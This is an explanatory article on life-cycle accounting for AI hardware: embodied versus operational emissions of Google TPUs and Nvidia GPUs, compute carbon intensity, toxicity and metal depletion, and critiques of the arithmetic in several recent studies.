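# Embodied Energy and Life-Cycle Accounting for AI Compute

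## What counting the full energy of AI compute involves

AI compute is the arithmetic computers do to train AI models and run them for users. Most of it happens on accelerators, chips specialised for that arithmetic. Nvidia sells graphics processors (GPUs) for this purpose, and Google designs Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) for its own data centres. Makers rate an accelerator by how much arithmetic it does per watt while working. This rating leaves out the energy used to make the chip, its memory, the server and the building, as well as the energy the machine uses when it is switched on but idle.

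Embodied energy is the energy used to make, transport, house and dispose of hardware. Operational energy is the electricity used to run it, including cooling and losses in power equipment. Analysts divide greenhouse gas emissions the same way and measure them in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent (kg CO2e), which expresses each gas as the mass of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming, usually over a hundred years.

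The usual method for adding all this up is life-cycle assessment (LCA), a standardised count of a product's impacts over its life cycle. The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2020), describes the life cycle as running "from raw material acquisition or generation from natural resources to final disposal". ISO (2006) divides the assessment into four phases. The analyst sets the goal and scope, compiles an inventory of the energy and materials that flow through each stage, converts the inventory into impacts such as kg CO2e, and interprets the result.

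The standard leaves much to the analyst, starting with the choice of functional unit, which is what each total refers to. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) uses the production of one graphics card. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025), from a Google team, uses one AI computer in a data centre, meaning the accelerators plus the ordinary server that feeds them data. *More than Carbon* (Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2025) uses the complete training of one model on Nvidia's A100 GPU in a stated place and year. All three papers report kg CO2e, but readers must convert the totals to a common functional unit before comparing them.

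### From wafer to scrap

The life cycle of an accelerator such as Nvidia's B200 starts with mining and refining, which burn fuel to produce silicon, copper, process chemicals and specialty gases. A fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, then builds the processor layer by layer. Most of the energy used at this stage is electricity for running the machines and keeping the air and water clean. Finer circuits need more steps and more precise equipment, so each square centimetre of silicon takes more energy to process than it did a generation earlier.

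Other fabs, often in other countries, make the memory chips. Packaging plants stack these into high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and mount the stacks beside the processor. Other factories make the circuit boards and copper heatsinks, and an assembly plant puts the pieces together.

A cradle-to-gate assessment ends when the product leaves that plant. Nvidia's product carbon footprints, the emissions totals it publishes for single products, end there too. Nvidia reports 2,274 kg CO2e for one board of eight B200s. Memory accounts for 49% of it, processors and other integrated circuits for 28%, cooling parts for 12%, assembly for 5.6% and transport for 0.3%. The summary has no total in kilowatt-hours (kWh), and the energy shares could differ from these emissions shares.

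The transport share is tiny partly because the count ends before the finished board is shipped. Schneider and colleagues included transport after the factory. For a server with eight TPU v5e chips, they estimated 2,277 kg CO2e from manufacturing and 471 kg from transport, about a sixth of the two combined, with the electronics flown from Asia to the United States.

The host server that holds the accelerator also has embodied energy, as do the data centre's racks, switches, transformers, chillers and building. A building outlasts several generations of machines, so analysts divide its embodied energy among them.

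During the years an accelerator runs, electricity also goes to the host's processor and memory, spare machines kept ready for surges in demand, and cooling. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) counts all of these for AI models that serve users, whereas earlier measurements had mostly covered only the active accelerators. Operators report a building's overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. The industry group The Green Grid devised the ratio, and ISO (2026) revised it. Google's average for 2024 was 1.10, so for every 100 kWh that reached its computers, another 10 kWh went to cooling and losses. PUE covers only operational energy and does not distinguish between electricity used by idle and busy servers.

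A cradle-to-grave assessment extends to the end of a machine's life, when recyclers haul it away, shred the boards and smelt out the copper and precious metals. This takes energy but can also reduce mining. Schneider and colleagues estimated that recovered material could offset up to 4% of embodied emissions, but to be cautious they did not subtract it from their total. Falk and colleagues did not subtract an offset either, and they warn that their databases omit illegal and informal dumping, so their disposal figures are probably too low.

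### Energy, emissions and money

Kilowatt-hours, kilograms of CO2e and dollars measure different things, so changing the unit can change the order of a ranking. In *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026*, Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki (2026) estimated the hourly electricity bill and emissions of the largest supercomputers from their power draw. These estimates cover only the machines' operation.

| Supercomputer | Power (MW) | Electricity ($ per hour) | Emissions (kg CO2e per hour) |
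|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, Illinois | 38.69 | 5,726 | 12,380 |
| El Capitan, California | 29.68 | 4,392 | 6,529 |
| Frontier, Tennessee | 22.78 | 3,371 | 8,200 |
| JUPITER, Germany | 15.87 | 4,522 | 6,030 |

Aurora ranks worst in every column, but the order of the other systems differs from column to column. JUPITER draws the least power but has the second-highest bill, because German electricity costs nearly twice as much as American electricity. Frontier has the smallest bill but the second-highest emissions.

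Each stage's share of an accelerator's emissions shifts in the same way, because companies make chips on one grid and run them on another. Falk and colleagues assumed Taiwan's grid for making the A100's processor and calculated the climate impact of training one model in Iowa and another in France. The card draws 400 watts in both places, but running it caused 96.8% of the emissions in Iowa and 86.9% in France, where most electricity is nuclear. The other stages' share rose from about 3% to about 13%, although making the card took the same energy. The French case also counts fuel taken from the ground, including uranium, which is the closest the study comes to an energy count. Running accounted for 98.5% of that fuel, so the other stages made up 1.5% of the fuel but 13% of the emissions.

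The electricity used by the factories also matters. Greenpeace's *NVIDIA's FY2026 sustainability report reveals Scope 3 emissions have nearly tripled* reports a renewable share of only 24% among the top 20 manufacturing suppliers in East Asia. A company does not change that share by buying clean power for its data centres, and whether those purchases count depends on whether the accounting rules are location-based or market-based.

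Some fab emissions don't come from energy use. Fabs etch and clean with fluorinated gases, some of them thousands of times more warming than carbon dioxide, and a little escapes. The chipmaker TSMC attributes only about half of its emissions to purchased electricity, according to Schneider and colleagues. The rest comes from escaped gas, burnt fuel and suppliers. A carbon footprint therefore can't be safely converted back into kilowatt-hours. Suppose a chip's footprint is 150 kg CO2e, half of it from electricity on a grid that emits 0.5 kg per kWh. The chip took 150 kWh of electricity, but dividing the whole footprint by the grid figure gives 300 kWh. Cooling systems also leak refrigerant, and *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), which covers a French supercomputer, counts each kilogram lost as 1,430 kg CO2e.

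The ranking of making a GPU against running it changes most when the measure is money. An H100, the GPU Nvidia sold before the B200, cost about $40,000 in its year of release, according to *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025). Nvidia's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* lists 1,312 kg CO2e for making a board of eight and a typical draw of 5,600 watts, or 164 kg and 700 watts per GPU. Running one GPU continuously for five years at a PUE of 1.10 uses roughly 34,000 kWh. At the American electricity price and the Tennessee grid figure that Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki use, that electricity costs about $5,000 and emits about 12,000 kg CO2e. Running the GPU therefore emits about 70 times as much CO2e as making it, while buying it costs about eight times as much as powering it.

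Both ratios are rough, because the 164 kg leaves out the host server and the building, and the purchase price includes Nvidia's profit, which took no energy to produce. Even so, this calculation is hard to reconcile with Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki's statement that electricity and cooling now dominate the total cost of the very largest machines. Electricity would have to cost eight times as much to match the release price of an H100.

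### Energy per FLOP

To compare a chip that lasts three years with a faster one that lasts six, analysts divide by the work done. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers, and an exaFLOP is 10^18 of them. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations in a second. An accelerator has a speed in FLOP/s and, by the day it retires, a lifetime total in FLOPs. With that total, the full energy cost of a computation is:

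energy per FLOP = (embodied energy ÷ lifetime FLOPs) + (operational energy ÷ lifetime FLOPs)

The efficiency rating on a data sheet covers only the second term, operational energy. A watt is a joule per second, so FLOP/s per watt equals FLOPs per joule, and its inverse is joules per FLOP. That figure is the operational energy per FLOP only if the speed is the one the chip achieves on real work and the watts include the whole machine and its cooling.

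The first term spreads the hardware's one-off embodied energy over the computation it delivers. For example, a hypothetical accelerator has an embodied energy of 4,000 kWh, set high to make the effect visible. When kept busy, it performs 10,000 exaFLOPs a year and uses 8,000 kWh, including cooling.

| Case | Lifetime exaFLOPs | Embodied (kWh per exaFLOP) | Operational (kWh per exaFLOP) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
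| 5 years, always busy | 50,000 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 2.5 years, always busy | 25,000 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 5 years, half busy, no power when idle | 25,000 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 5 years, half busy, quarter power when idle | 25,000 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.16 |

If power draw is proportional to work, halving a machine's useful life has the same effect as halving its utilisation. The machine delivers half as many FLOPs, so embodied energy per FLOP doubles while operational energy per FLOP stays the same. If the machine also draws power when idle, low utilisation raises both, because the idle electricity is spread over the FLOPs from the busy hours. Extending useful life then also raises operational energy per FLOP if the machine is used less in the added years. For example, keeping an old machine switched on for occasional jobs lowers its embodied energy per FLOP but raises its operational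 energy per FLOP.

Accelerators draw noticeable power even when idle. Falk and colleagues use 85 watts for an idle A100 and 400 watts for one at work. An A100 that is busy half the time therefore needs 485 watt-hours for each hour of useful work, 21% more than one that is always busy, and its embodied impact per useful hour is twice as high. Idle power may be a larger share for whole servers, as Schneider and colleagues cite an older estimate that an idle machine uses about 60% of its average power.

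Useful life is largely an assumption. Falk and colleagues assume three years for a GPU, while Schneider and colleagues assume six for a machine and twenty for a data centre. The Lucie 7B assessment allows ten years for computing hardware and twenty for the cooling system. Making the hardware emitted 748 tonnes CO2e and making the cooling system emitted 612, but over those lifespans they come to about 75 and 31 tonnes per year. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, draws GPU lifespans at random between three and seven years. It also treats its embodied figures as uncertain by at least a factor of two, because two public sources disagreed by about that much on the same GPU boards.

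Embodied emissions per FLOP depend heavily on how lifetime FLOPs are estimated. Nvidia gives the manufacturing emissions of its B200 board as 0.50 grams CO2e per exaFLOP, while Schneider and colleagues get 38 grams of embodied emissions per exaFLOP for Google's TPU v6e, a chip of similar age. Emissions per chip explain only a factor of about 2.4 of this 76-fold gap, since Google's 692 kg includes the host, freight and part of the building, while Nvidia's 284 kg does not. The remaining factor of about 30 comes from lifetime work. Nvidia's figure implies about four years of non-stop running at the board's peak rating, which assumes the chips can skip many multiplications by zero. Google's figure uses the operations its chips recorded, which average about a tenth of peak for the v6e. Part of the gap is real because the B200 has a higher peak rating, but most of it comes from dividing Nvidia's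 emissions by potential work and Google's by recorded work.

### Three views of what matters

Three views of these costs are in circulation, and because they do not all count the same quantity, more than one can be right.

One view is that running the machines accounts for most of the life-cycle footprint of AI compute, so efficient chips and clean electricity deserve most of the effort. The best-known support for this view is Google's TPU study, which counts emissions.

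Another view is that manufacturing is undercounted, because chipmakers disclose little and greener data centres do not reduce emissions from chip factories. Morand and colleagues support this view with evidence on emissions and metal use, and find that the carbon footprint of producing a graphics card has risen steadily since 2013.

The last claim is that capital cost outweighs both, since an H100 cost several times more to buy than to power, so a shortage of money would slow the growth of compute well before the energy bill did. Because this claim is about dollars, an assessment in kWh or kg CO2e cannot settle it.

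## The view that running the machines dominates

Google's hardware researchers are the main defenders of the view that running AI chips causes most of their life-cycle emissions. David Patterson, a Google engineer and emeritus Berkeley professor, co-wrote the company's TPU study. In an essay on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, he argues for this view and recommends favouring efficient chips and clean grids. He adds that embodied emissions are harder to cut than operational ones because more than 100 vendors supply parts for Google's AI servers.

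### The TPU study

Schneider and colleagues assessed five TPU types: v4i, v4, v5e, v5p and v6e, which Google also calls Trillium. To assess operation, they used power readings from TPU machines running across Google's data centres rather than rated power, added the electricity for cooling, and assumed that each machine would run for six years. Their functional unit is the accelerators plus the host server, which excludes the manufacture and operation of racks, network equipment and separate storage machines.

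The v5p, which Google introduced in 2023 for training large models, illustrates the result. Four of these chips share one host, so each is assigned a quarter of the host's emissions. The table gives emissions per chip over six years.

| Source of emissions, TPU v5p | kg CO2e per chip |
|---|---|
| Making the TPU | 585 |
| Share of the host server | 299 |
| Share of the data centre building | 218 |
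| All embodied emissions (rounded separately) | 1,101 |
| Electricity, market-based | 4,288 |
| Electricity, location-based | 11,532 |

Under market-based accounting, which credits Google for the clean power it has bought, embodied emissions are 1,101 kg out of 5,389 kg, or about 20%. Under location-based accounting, which uses the average emissions of the local grids regardless of those purchases, the embodied share is about 9% (1,101 kg out of 12,633 kg). Patterson, summarizing the study, attributes 70% to 90% of lifetime emissions to operation.

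Electricity accounts for so much of the total because the machines draw a lot of power and run almost constantly. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* gives the company's location-based average for 2023 as 366 grams of CO2e per kWh. At that rate, 11,532 kg corresponds to about 31,500 kWh per chip, or 600 watts continuously for six years, including cooling and a quarter of a host. The electricity emissions overtake the embodied emissions after about seven months on the location-based count and about a year and a half on the market-based one. Smartphones, by contrast, use little power and people replace them early. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) puts the embodied share of a smartphone's emissions at 87%.

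These are shares of emissions, and the embodied share of energy is probably smaller. A wind power contract lowers a chip's market-based operating emissions but not the electricity it uses, so the location-based 9% is a better guide to energy. Even that is probably too high, because fabs leak gases that add to emissions but not to energy use, and many fabs run on dirtier grids.

Google's designers also care about performance per watt because electricity for new data centres is hard to get. Jouppi and colleagues report that performance per watt now matters more than performance per dollar of total ownership cost. The limited power supply would remain a reason to prioritise it even if embodied emissions turned out to be much larger.

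### Compute carbon intensity

To compare generations of TPU, Schneider and colleagues defined compute carbon intensity (CCI), the grams of CO2e emitted for each exaFLOP the chip actually performs. It has the same two terms as energy per FLOP:

total CCI = embodied CCI + operational CCI

The embodied term is again the one-off cost divided by lifetime FLOPs. Operational CCI takes one more step. If a machine uses *E* kWh to perform *N* exaFLOPs, and the grid emits *F* grams per kWh, the machine emits *F* × *E* grams. Dividing by *N* gives *F* ÷ (*N* ÷ *E*). The term in brackets is exaFLOPs per kWh, which is performance per watt in other units. Hence:

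operational CCI = grid emission factor ÷ measured performance per watt

The v5p's location-based operational CCI in the 2025 study is 605 grams per exaFLOP. Dividing its 11,532 kg of lifetime operational emissions by 605 grams gives a lifetime output of about 19,000 exaFLOPs, an average of 100 trillion FLOP/s, or 22% of the chip's peak rating. At 600 watts, the chip performs 0.6 exaFLOPs per kWh, and dividing 366 grams per kWh by that figure again gives roughly 605 grams per exaFLOP. Using the peak rating instead of the average would make the result more than four times too low.

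CCI can also be used to estimate emissions from a count of arithmetic operations. Jouppi and colleagues use the example of training OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which took about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOPs, or 314,000 exaFLOPs. At their total market-based CCI for the v5p of 265 grams per exaFLOP, the run would emit about 83 × 10^6 grams of CO2e, or 83 tonnes. They report "83 million metric tons", which is a million times too much. The smaller number is consistent with the chip totals. It would take the whole working lives of 16 or 17 v5p chips to perform 314,000 exaFLOPs, and at 5.4 tonnes each they would emit just under 90 tonnes.

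The 83 tonnes are for a hypothetical run, since OpenAI trained GPT-3 about three years before the v5p existed. The figure also counts Google's clean-power purchases. At the location-based rate Google published in 2026 (712 grams per exaFLOP), the electricity alone would account for about 224 tonnes.

### Ironwood, and why the older chips' figures moved

*AI infrastructure efficiency* (Huang and Patterson, 2026) compares Ironwood, Google's seventh TPU generation (2025), with the v4 and v5p using power readings from January 2026. Jouppi and colleagues repeat the results. Ironwood's operational CO2e per exaFLOP is about 3.7 times lower than the v5p's, and its embodied CO2e is about 3.8 times lower. Its embodied share is about 23% under market-based accounting and 8% under location-based accounting, close to the v5p's 20% and 9%.

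Ironwood has about the same split between operating and manufacturing emissions as v5p, even though it uses almost three quarters less electricity per FLOP. Manufacturing emissions per FLOP fell by about as much, because Ironwood chips in Google's fleet perform about five times as many FLOPs as v5p chips, and CCI divides both kinds of emissions by FLOPs. The ratios imply that an Ironwood chip draws about 1.35 times the power of a v5p and takes about 1.3 times the emissions to make. As long as new chips follow this pattern, better hardware alone will not stop electricity from dominating emissions.

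The location-based operational CCI of the older chips is higher in the 2026 update than in the 2025 study. It rose from 709 to 793 grams per exaFLOP for the v4 and from 605 to 712 for the v5p, so both chips appear to have become more carbon-intensive over time.

The grid does not explain the difference, because Google's location-based average fell from 366 grams per kWh in 2023 to 345 in 2024. Huang and Patterson applied the 2024 average. The ratio between the two electricity totals in the 2025 study matches the ratio between the 2023 factors, which suggests that the study used those factors. Dividing each CCI by the matching factor gives the underlying electricity use.

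| Chip | 2025 study (kWh per exaFLOP) | 2026 update (kWh per exaFLOP) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 1.94 | 2.30 | +19% |
| TPU v5p | 1.65 | 2.06 | +25% |
| Ironwood | – | 0.57 | – |

So the older chips were using more electricity for each useful operation in January 2026 than when Google first measured them. Huang and Patterson do not break down this change, saying only that CCI varies between periods as energy use and utilisation fluctuate. One plausible cause is that Google moved its most demanding work to Ironwood and left the older chips with lighter or patchier jobs, so more idle power is counted toward each FLOP. The statistical method may also contribute. To compare chips fairly, the researchers reweight their readings so that the chips in a group have similar patterns of busy and idle time, and adding Ironwood to the group could change the pattern that the v4 and v5p have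 to match. Huang and Patterson describe this step only for the smaller, general-purpose TPUs, so its effect here is a guess.

Some of Ironwood's lead therefore comes from a less efficient baseline. Ironwood uses about 2.9 times less electricity per exaFLOP than the v5p as Google measured it for the 2025 study, and 3.7 times less than the v5p of January 2026. Both gains are large but fall well short of the nearly sixfold rise in peak performance per watt.

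Google's market-based emissions factor fell from 135 to 94 grams per kWh between 2023 and 2024 as it bought more clean power. As a result, the v5p's market-based operational CCI fell from about 225 to about 194 grams, even though each exaFLOP took a quarter more electricity.

The same effect makes it harder to interpret the gains that Huang and Patterson report for the general-purpose chips. They found that Trillium's total CCI fell 20% in 15 months, to 125 grams per exaFLOP, so it must have started at about 156 grams, of which 38 were embodied emissions. Applying the new factor to the other 118 grams, and changing nothing else, gives a total of about 120 grams. If the two figures use different years' factors, as they seem to, the cleaner power purchases explain the whole improvement. They can't explain all of the v5e's 43% fall, for which Huang and Patterson point to a 72% rise in average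 utilisation.

### How well the result travels

Google's measurements of its own chatbot also support this view. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* reports that the median text prompt to the Gemini app in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours. The electricity caused 0.023 grams of CO2e under market-based accounting, and the hardware added 0.010 grams, about 30% of the total. With location-based accounting, the hardware's share would be about 11%. This evidence is not fully independent of Schneider and colleagues' results, because the hardware figure comes from them.

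In the same measurements, the electricity used per median prompt fell 33-fold over the year to May 2025, mostly through better models and software. Embodied hardware emissions per prompt fell 36-fold, because each prompt took up fewer machine-hours. These results weaken the inference, which people draw from the view that running the machines dominates, that more efficient software mainly saves electricity.

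Outside Google, *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a review of research on the footprint of AI systems, reports that many studies find that operational emissions dominate. It cites two studies for this, one of which is the Google study, so agreement in the literature is less widespread than "many" suggests.

There is also a well-known result on the other side. In 2021 Udit Gupta and colleagues concluded from the environmental reports of Facebook and Google that most of a cloud company's emissions come from construction and from making hardware. In his SIGARCH essay Patterson gives three reasons for the conflict:

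- Most large cloud companies lower their reported electricity emissions with certificates for clean power generated elsewhere, without buying the power itself. In 2023 such certificates covered 53% of Microsoft's energy and, by Patterson's account, none of Google's.
- Annual company reports typically book the whole embodied cost of a machine in the year of purchase, whereas a life-cycle assessment spreads it over the machine's life. The reports also take in offices and consumer devices.
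- Gupta and colleagues included storage and general-purpose servers, which draw less power than AI machines and so have a larger embodied share.

The certificates cannot be the main reason for Google if it buys none. Yet its parent company's inventory shows the pattern that Gupta and colleagues described. According to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*, Alphabet reported 8.98 million tonnes of CO2e for 2025 from capital goods, mostly servers and buildings, including a small amount from the use of products it sold. Purchased energy came to 2.8 million tonnes market-based and 15.1 million tonnes location-based. Emissions from capital goods were therefore about three times those from purchased energy on the market-based count, and a little over half on the location-based count. The inventory covers everything Alphabet builds and runs, so it does not contradict the figures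 for a single TPU.

Patterson treats amortisation as the more accurate method, and it is for choosing between two chip designs. But making a chip releases emissions before anyone switches it on, which matters when a fleet is growing fast. If a company doubles its purchases of v5p chips every year and keeps each one for six years, its working fleet is only about twice the latest year's purchases. For each new chip, it causes 1,101 kg of embodied emissions that year and about 1,400 kg of market-based emissions from powering the fleet. Embodied emissions are therefore 44% of the year's total, compared with 20% over the life of a single chip. On the location-based count, the shares are 23% and 9%. Operation is still the larger source on both counts, but on the market-based count the margin is hardly large enough to say that it dominates.

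Operation also stops dominating on clean grids. The v5p's embodied and operational emissions are equal when the electricity emits about 35 grams per kWh, roughly a tenth of Google's location-based average. France's grid is below that. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* uses 21.7 grams per kWh for the supercomputer Jean Zay and splits the emissions of the machines used for the training about 46% embodied to 54% operational. On the same grid, a v5p's emissions would be about 62% embodied over six years and about half embodied over ten years, the lifespan in the French assessment. So two unrelated sets of hardware data agree quite well when the grid and lifespan match. Patterson accepts the point in principle, and expects operation to fall to 40% to 50% of the total if data centres get 90% of their energy from carbon-free sources.

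The view therefore applies to AI machines that run nearly all the time on ordinary grids. Most AI hardware runs in those conditions, but if a company follows Patterson's advice and moves to a place like Oslo, where he puts the carbon intensity of electricity at about 10 grams per kWh, its remaining emissions would be mostly embodied.

### What outsiders cannot check

Google assessed its own chips using its own power readings, and it has a commercial interest in TPUs looking efficient. Most of the inputs are private, including die size, the area of silicon in each processor. Fab emissions grow with that area, so nobody outside Google can reproduce the 585 kg figure for a v5p from public data on chipmaking.

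The narrow boundary probably favours this view too. The functional unit leaves out the optical switches that link an Ironwood supercomputer's 9,216 chips, as well as the racks, cabling and storage. This equipment also uses electricity, so leaving it out lowers both the operational and embodied totals. But storage in particular uses little power relative to what it takes to make, so counting it would raise the embodied share.

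CCI is also limited because it counts every FLOP equally, so a chip kept busy with wasteful calculations would still score well. Huang and Patterson credit part of the gains to 8-bit arithmetic, which uses less precise numbers and lets Ironwood perform twice as many operations per second as 16-bit arithmetic does. This lowers grams per FLOP, but each FLOP does less work. They also credit mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each input and so need fewer FLOPs per answer. That lowers emissions per answer but has no obvious effect on emissions per FLOP.

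None of these weaknesses is likely to overturn the result for a single chip on an average grid. If making the TPU emitted twice what Google reports, the v5p's embodied share would rise from 20% to 28% under market-based accounting and from 9% to 13% under location-based accounting. For the share to reach half, embodied emissions would have to be nearly four times Google's market-based figure, or more than ten times its location-based one.

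## The view that manufacturing is undercounted

People who hold this view can accept Google's arithmetic for a single TPU but object that it covers too little. It counts only greenhouse gases, although mining copper and processing silicon do other damage, and it assesses one chip at a time, although companies buy more chips every year. The 2021 result from Gupta and colleagues, based on whole-company reports, supports an earlier version of this argument. Most of the evidence for this view is in kg CO2e, some concerns toxicity and metal use, and almost none is in kWh.

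### Harms that a carbon count leaves out

Falk and colleagues reviewed twelve earlier assessments of AI hardware and training and found that ten measured only carbon. They measured 16 kinds of impact for Nvidia's A100, following a method the European Union recommends for product footprints. These include climate change, toxicity to people and wildlife, water use, particulate pollution and the depletion of metals.

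The researchers took apart broken A100 cards from cloud companies, then weighed and measured the parts. They sorted the components into five groups, which were the casing, the copper heatsink, the circuit board, the modules that regulate power, and the package that holds the processor and its memory. For the chips, the area of silicon matters most because LCA databases give the impacts of a fab per square centimetre. Some of the silicon was sealed inside packages, so the researchers dissolved the packaging in hot sulfuric acid and measured the bare chips with a calliper.

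They then ground up every group except the casing, heated the powder to 500°C to destroy the plastic, and dissolved what remained in three different acid mixtures. They used a spectrometer to identify and measure the dissolved metals. Since factories waste some of the material they buy, the researchers added an allowance for losses, which was smaller for expensive elements. They used the results to correct the quantities of metal in a commercial LCA database.

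They spread each card's impacts over an assumed three years of continuous use, then applied the hourly figure to two training runs. BLOOM, an open language model trained in France, used about 1.1 million GPU-hours. For OpenAI's GPT-4, they assumed 57 million GPU-hours in Iowa.

| Impact | BLOOM, France | GPT-4, Iowa |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Running the card, 86.9% | Running the card, 96.8% |
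| Fossil resources, including uranium | Running the card, 98.5% | Running the card, 96.2% |
| Human toxicity, cancer | Making the card, 99.6% | Making the card, 94.5% |
| Depletion of minerals and metals | Making the card, 85.1% | Making the card, 71.2% |

Running the card was the largest source of impact in 11 of the 16 categories for BLOOM and in 10 for GPT-4. The paper's abstract puts running at 96% of BLOOM's climate impact, but the underlying tonnages (38.9 tonnes CO2e from running and 5.8 from everything else) give 87%. Making the card caused 83% of BLOOM's ozone depletion and 81% of GPT-4's freshwater eutrophication (nutrient pollution that feeds algae).

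The ranking of the card's parts also depends on which environmental impact is measured. The processor and its memory account for about 82% of the climate impact of making an A100, and the heatsink for about 4%. But the heatsink, which is 98% copper by weight, causes 80% of the metal depletion and 91% of the cancer toxicity. An engineer working only from the carbon figures would try to shrink the silicon and leave the copper unchanged.

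Correcting the metal quantities raised the card's depletion of minerals and metals by 33% and its carbon footprint by less than 2%. Falk and colleagues take the small carbon change as confirmation of earlier estimates of around 150 kg CO2e per card. This inference is weak because most of the card's carbon footprint comes from the electricity and gases that fabs use. Their laboratory work measured only what the card contains, and they took the fab figures from the database. When they used another database for the processor and memory, the climate impact of those components differed by around 50%. The study therefore shows that metals contribute little to the carbon footprint, but it leaves the fab figure about as uncertain as before.

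Falk and colleagues compare the seriousness of different impacts, which percentages within a category can't show, by dividing each impact by one person's yearly share of what the planet can absorb. Training GPT-4 uses up the yearly climate budget of 11,522 people, against 708 people for cancer toxicity and 678 for minerals and metals. By this measure, the climate impact of running the cards is still by far the largest problem. For manufacturing alone, however, climate ranks below both cancer toxicity and metals. Multiplying each figure by manufacturing's share of that impact gives about 670 people for cancer toxicity, 480 for metals and fewer than 350 for climate.

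The gap between climate impact and toxicity is smaller for BLOOM, which was trained in France. Its climate impact equals the budgets of 53 people, and its cancer toxicity from manufacturing, estimated by scaling down GPT-4's by GPU-hours, equals the budgets of about 13. The ratio is therefore about four, compared with sixteen in Iowa.

These budgets are rough, especially for toxicity. The toxicity unit is the estimated number of extra cancer cases across the whole human population, so it can't distinguish a slight risk to millions of people from a severe risk to one village near a mine. Falk and colleagues consider the distribution of risk part of the harm. Fabs are concentrated in East Asia, including drought-prone parts of Taiwan, and many people who live near mines, smelters and dumps get little use from AI.

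Counting harms other than carbon emissions doesn't always raise manufacturing's share. Power plants caused at least 95% of the particulate pollution in the French case and 86% of the water use in the Iowa case, so counting only carbon leaves out harms from operation as well as manufacturing.

More efficient chips and cleaner grids reduce the climate impact but do little about toxicity and metal depletion, which fall mainly when companies make fewer cards. When Falk and colleagues tested card lifespans from one to four years, the cancer toxicity of each training run roughly tripled at one year and fell by about a quarter at four years.

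### Growth that a per-chip count leaves out

In *Characterizing the Intergenerational Carbon Footprint of AI Infrastructure* (2026), Verheyden and Eeckhout of Ghent University use Google's own figures for three generations of TPU to study what happens when companies add new chips without retiring the old ones. The v6e emits 345 grams of CO2e per exaFLOP, compared with 1,011 grams for the v4i, a 2.93-fold reduction.

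Their model uses four numbers for each chip generation. *E* is the embodied emissions, and *R* is the emissions from one month of running, at the 366 grams per kWh that Google used for its location-based count. The speed *p* is the chip's performance in practice relative to the v4i, and *O* is how much the workload has grown.

| Chip and release date | *E* (kg CO2e) | *R* (kg CO2e per month) | *p* | *O* |
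|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4i, January 2020 | 386 | 43.57 | 1 | 1 |
| v5e, August 2023 | 402 | 43.11 | 1.16 | 219 |
| v6e, May 2024 | 692 | 79.99 | 5.36 | 677 |

If a generation has been running for *t* months, the model adds up emissions in two ways:

cumulative emissions = sum over generations of (*E* + *R* × *t*)

monthly emissions = sum over generations of (*E* ÷ *t* + *R*)

In the fixed-work case, Verheyden and Eeckhout divide *E* and *R* by *p*, because a company needs fewer chips when each one is faster. In the growing-work case, they also multiply both by *O*. They compare the totals six months after the v4i's release with those six months after the v6e's.

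| Change from v4i to v6e | Fixed work | Growing work |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative emissions | 5.98 times | 531 times |
| Monthly emissions | 1.44 times | 359 times |

The fixed-work result is less alarming than it looks. Six months after release, a v4i has caused 386 + 6 × 43.57 = 647 kg of emissions. By November 2024, after 58 months, it has caused 2,913 kg. The v5e adds 904 kg and the v6e adds 219 kg, which brings the total to 4,036 kg, or 6.2 times the starting figure. The published ratio is 5.98, and the difference probably comes from rounding the dates. But the v4i alone would have reached 4.5 times the starting figure if Google had never released another chip, because cumulative emissions rise as long as a machine runs.

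The name "fixed work" is also confusing, because the fleet's total work triples. Each new generation does as much work as the v4i while the older chips keep running. Monthly emissions rose 1.44-fold over the same period, so emissions per unit of work fell by about half.

The monthly formula overcounts embodied emissions because it divides *E* by the number of months since deployment. It assigns all 692 kg of a v6e's embodied emissions to the first month, 346 kg to the second and 115 kg to the sixth. Over six years, these amounts add up to about 4.9 times the emissions from making the chip. The division also produces the spikes in the paper's graphs whenever a new generation arrives.

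Correcting the flaw strengthens the case for growth. If each chip's embodied emissions are spread evenly over six years, a v6e accounts for 9.6 kg a month, and monthly emissions rise 2.2-fold at fixed work and about 420-fold with growing work. The published increases are smaller because the spike also inflates the v4i baseline.

Verheyden and Eeckhout also mistakenly describe the embodied figures as the footprint of a server with eight TPUs. They are Google's figures for one chip with its share of the host and building, as the running emissions confirm. At 366 grams per kWh, 43.11 kg a month is about 118 kWh, or an average of 160 watts, which is plausible for one v5e but far too little for eight. The error doesn't change the ratios between generations, because *E* and *R* are both per-chip figures.

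The multiplier *O* matters much more, because the 531-fold figure depends almost entirely on it. It comes from data that the research group Epoch AI collected on the computation used to train leading models, which grew about 4.5-fold a year. Applying that rate to the time between release dates gives both 219 and 677. So the model assumes that a fleet's entire workload grows as fast as the largest training runs.

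That assumption is hard to defend. Companies can train a bigger model by using more of the chips they already have or by running them for longer. A fleet also serves users, and Verheyden and Eeckhout note that Google processed 50 times as many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) in May 2025 as a year earlier. They chose the training trend partly because it is more conservative than the growth in tokens. But Google's electricity use per median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold over about the same year. If that saving had applied to all of those tokens, the electricity for serving them would have risen only about 1.5-fold. The two figures cover different products, so this is a loose check, but it shows how far a token count can overstate the growth in energy use.

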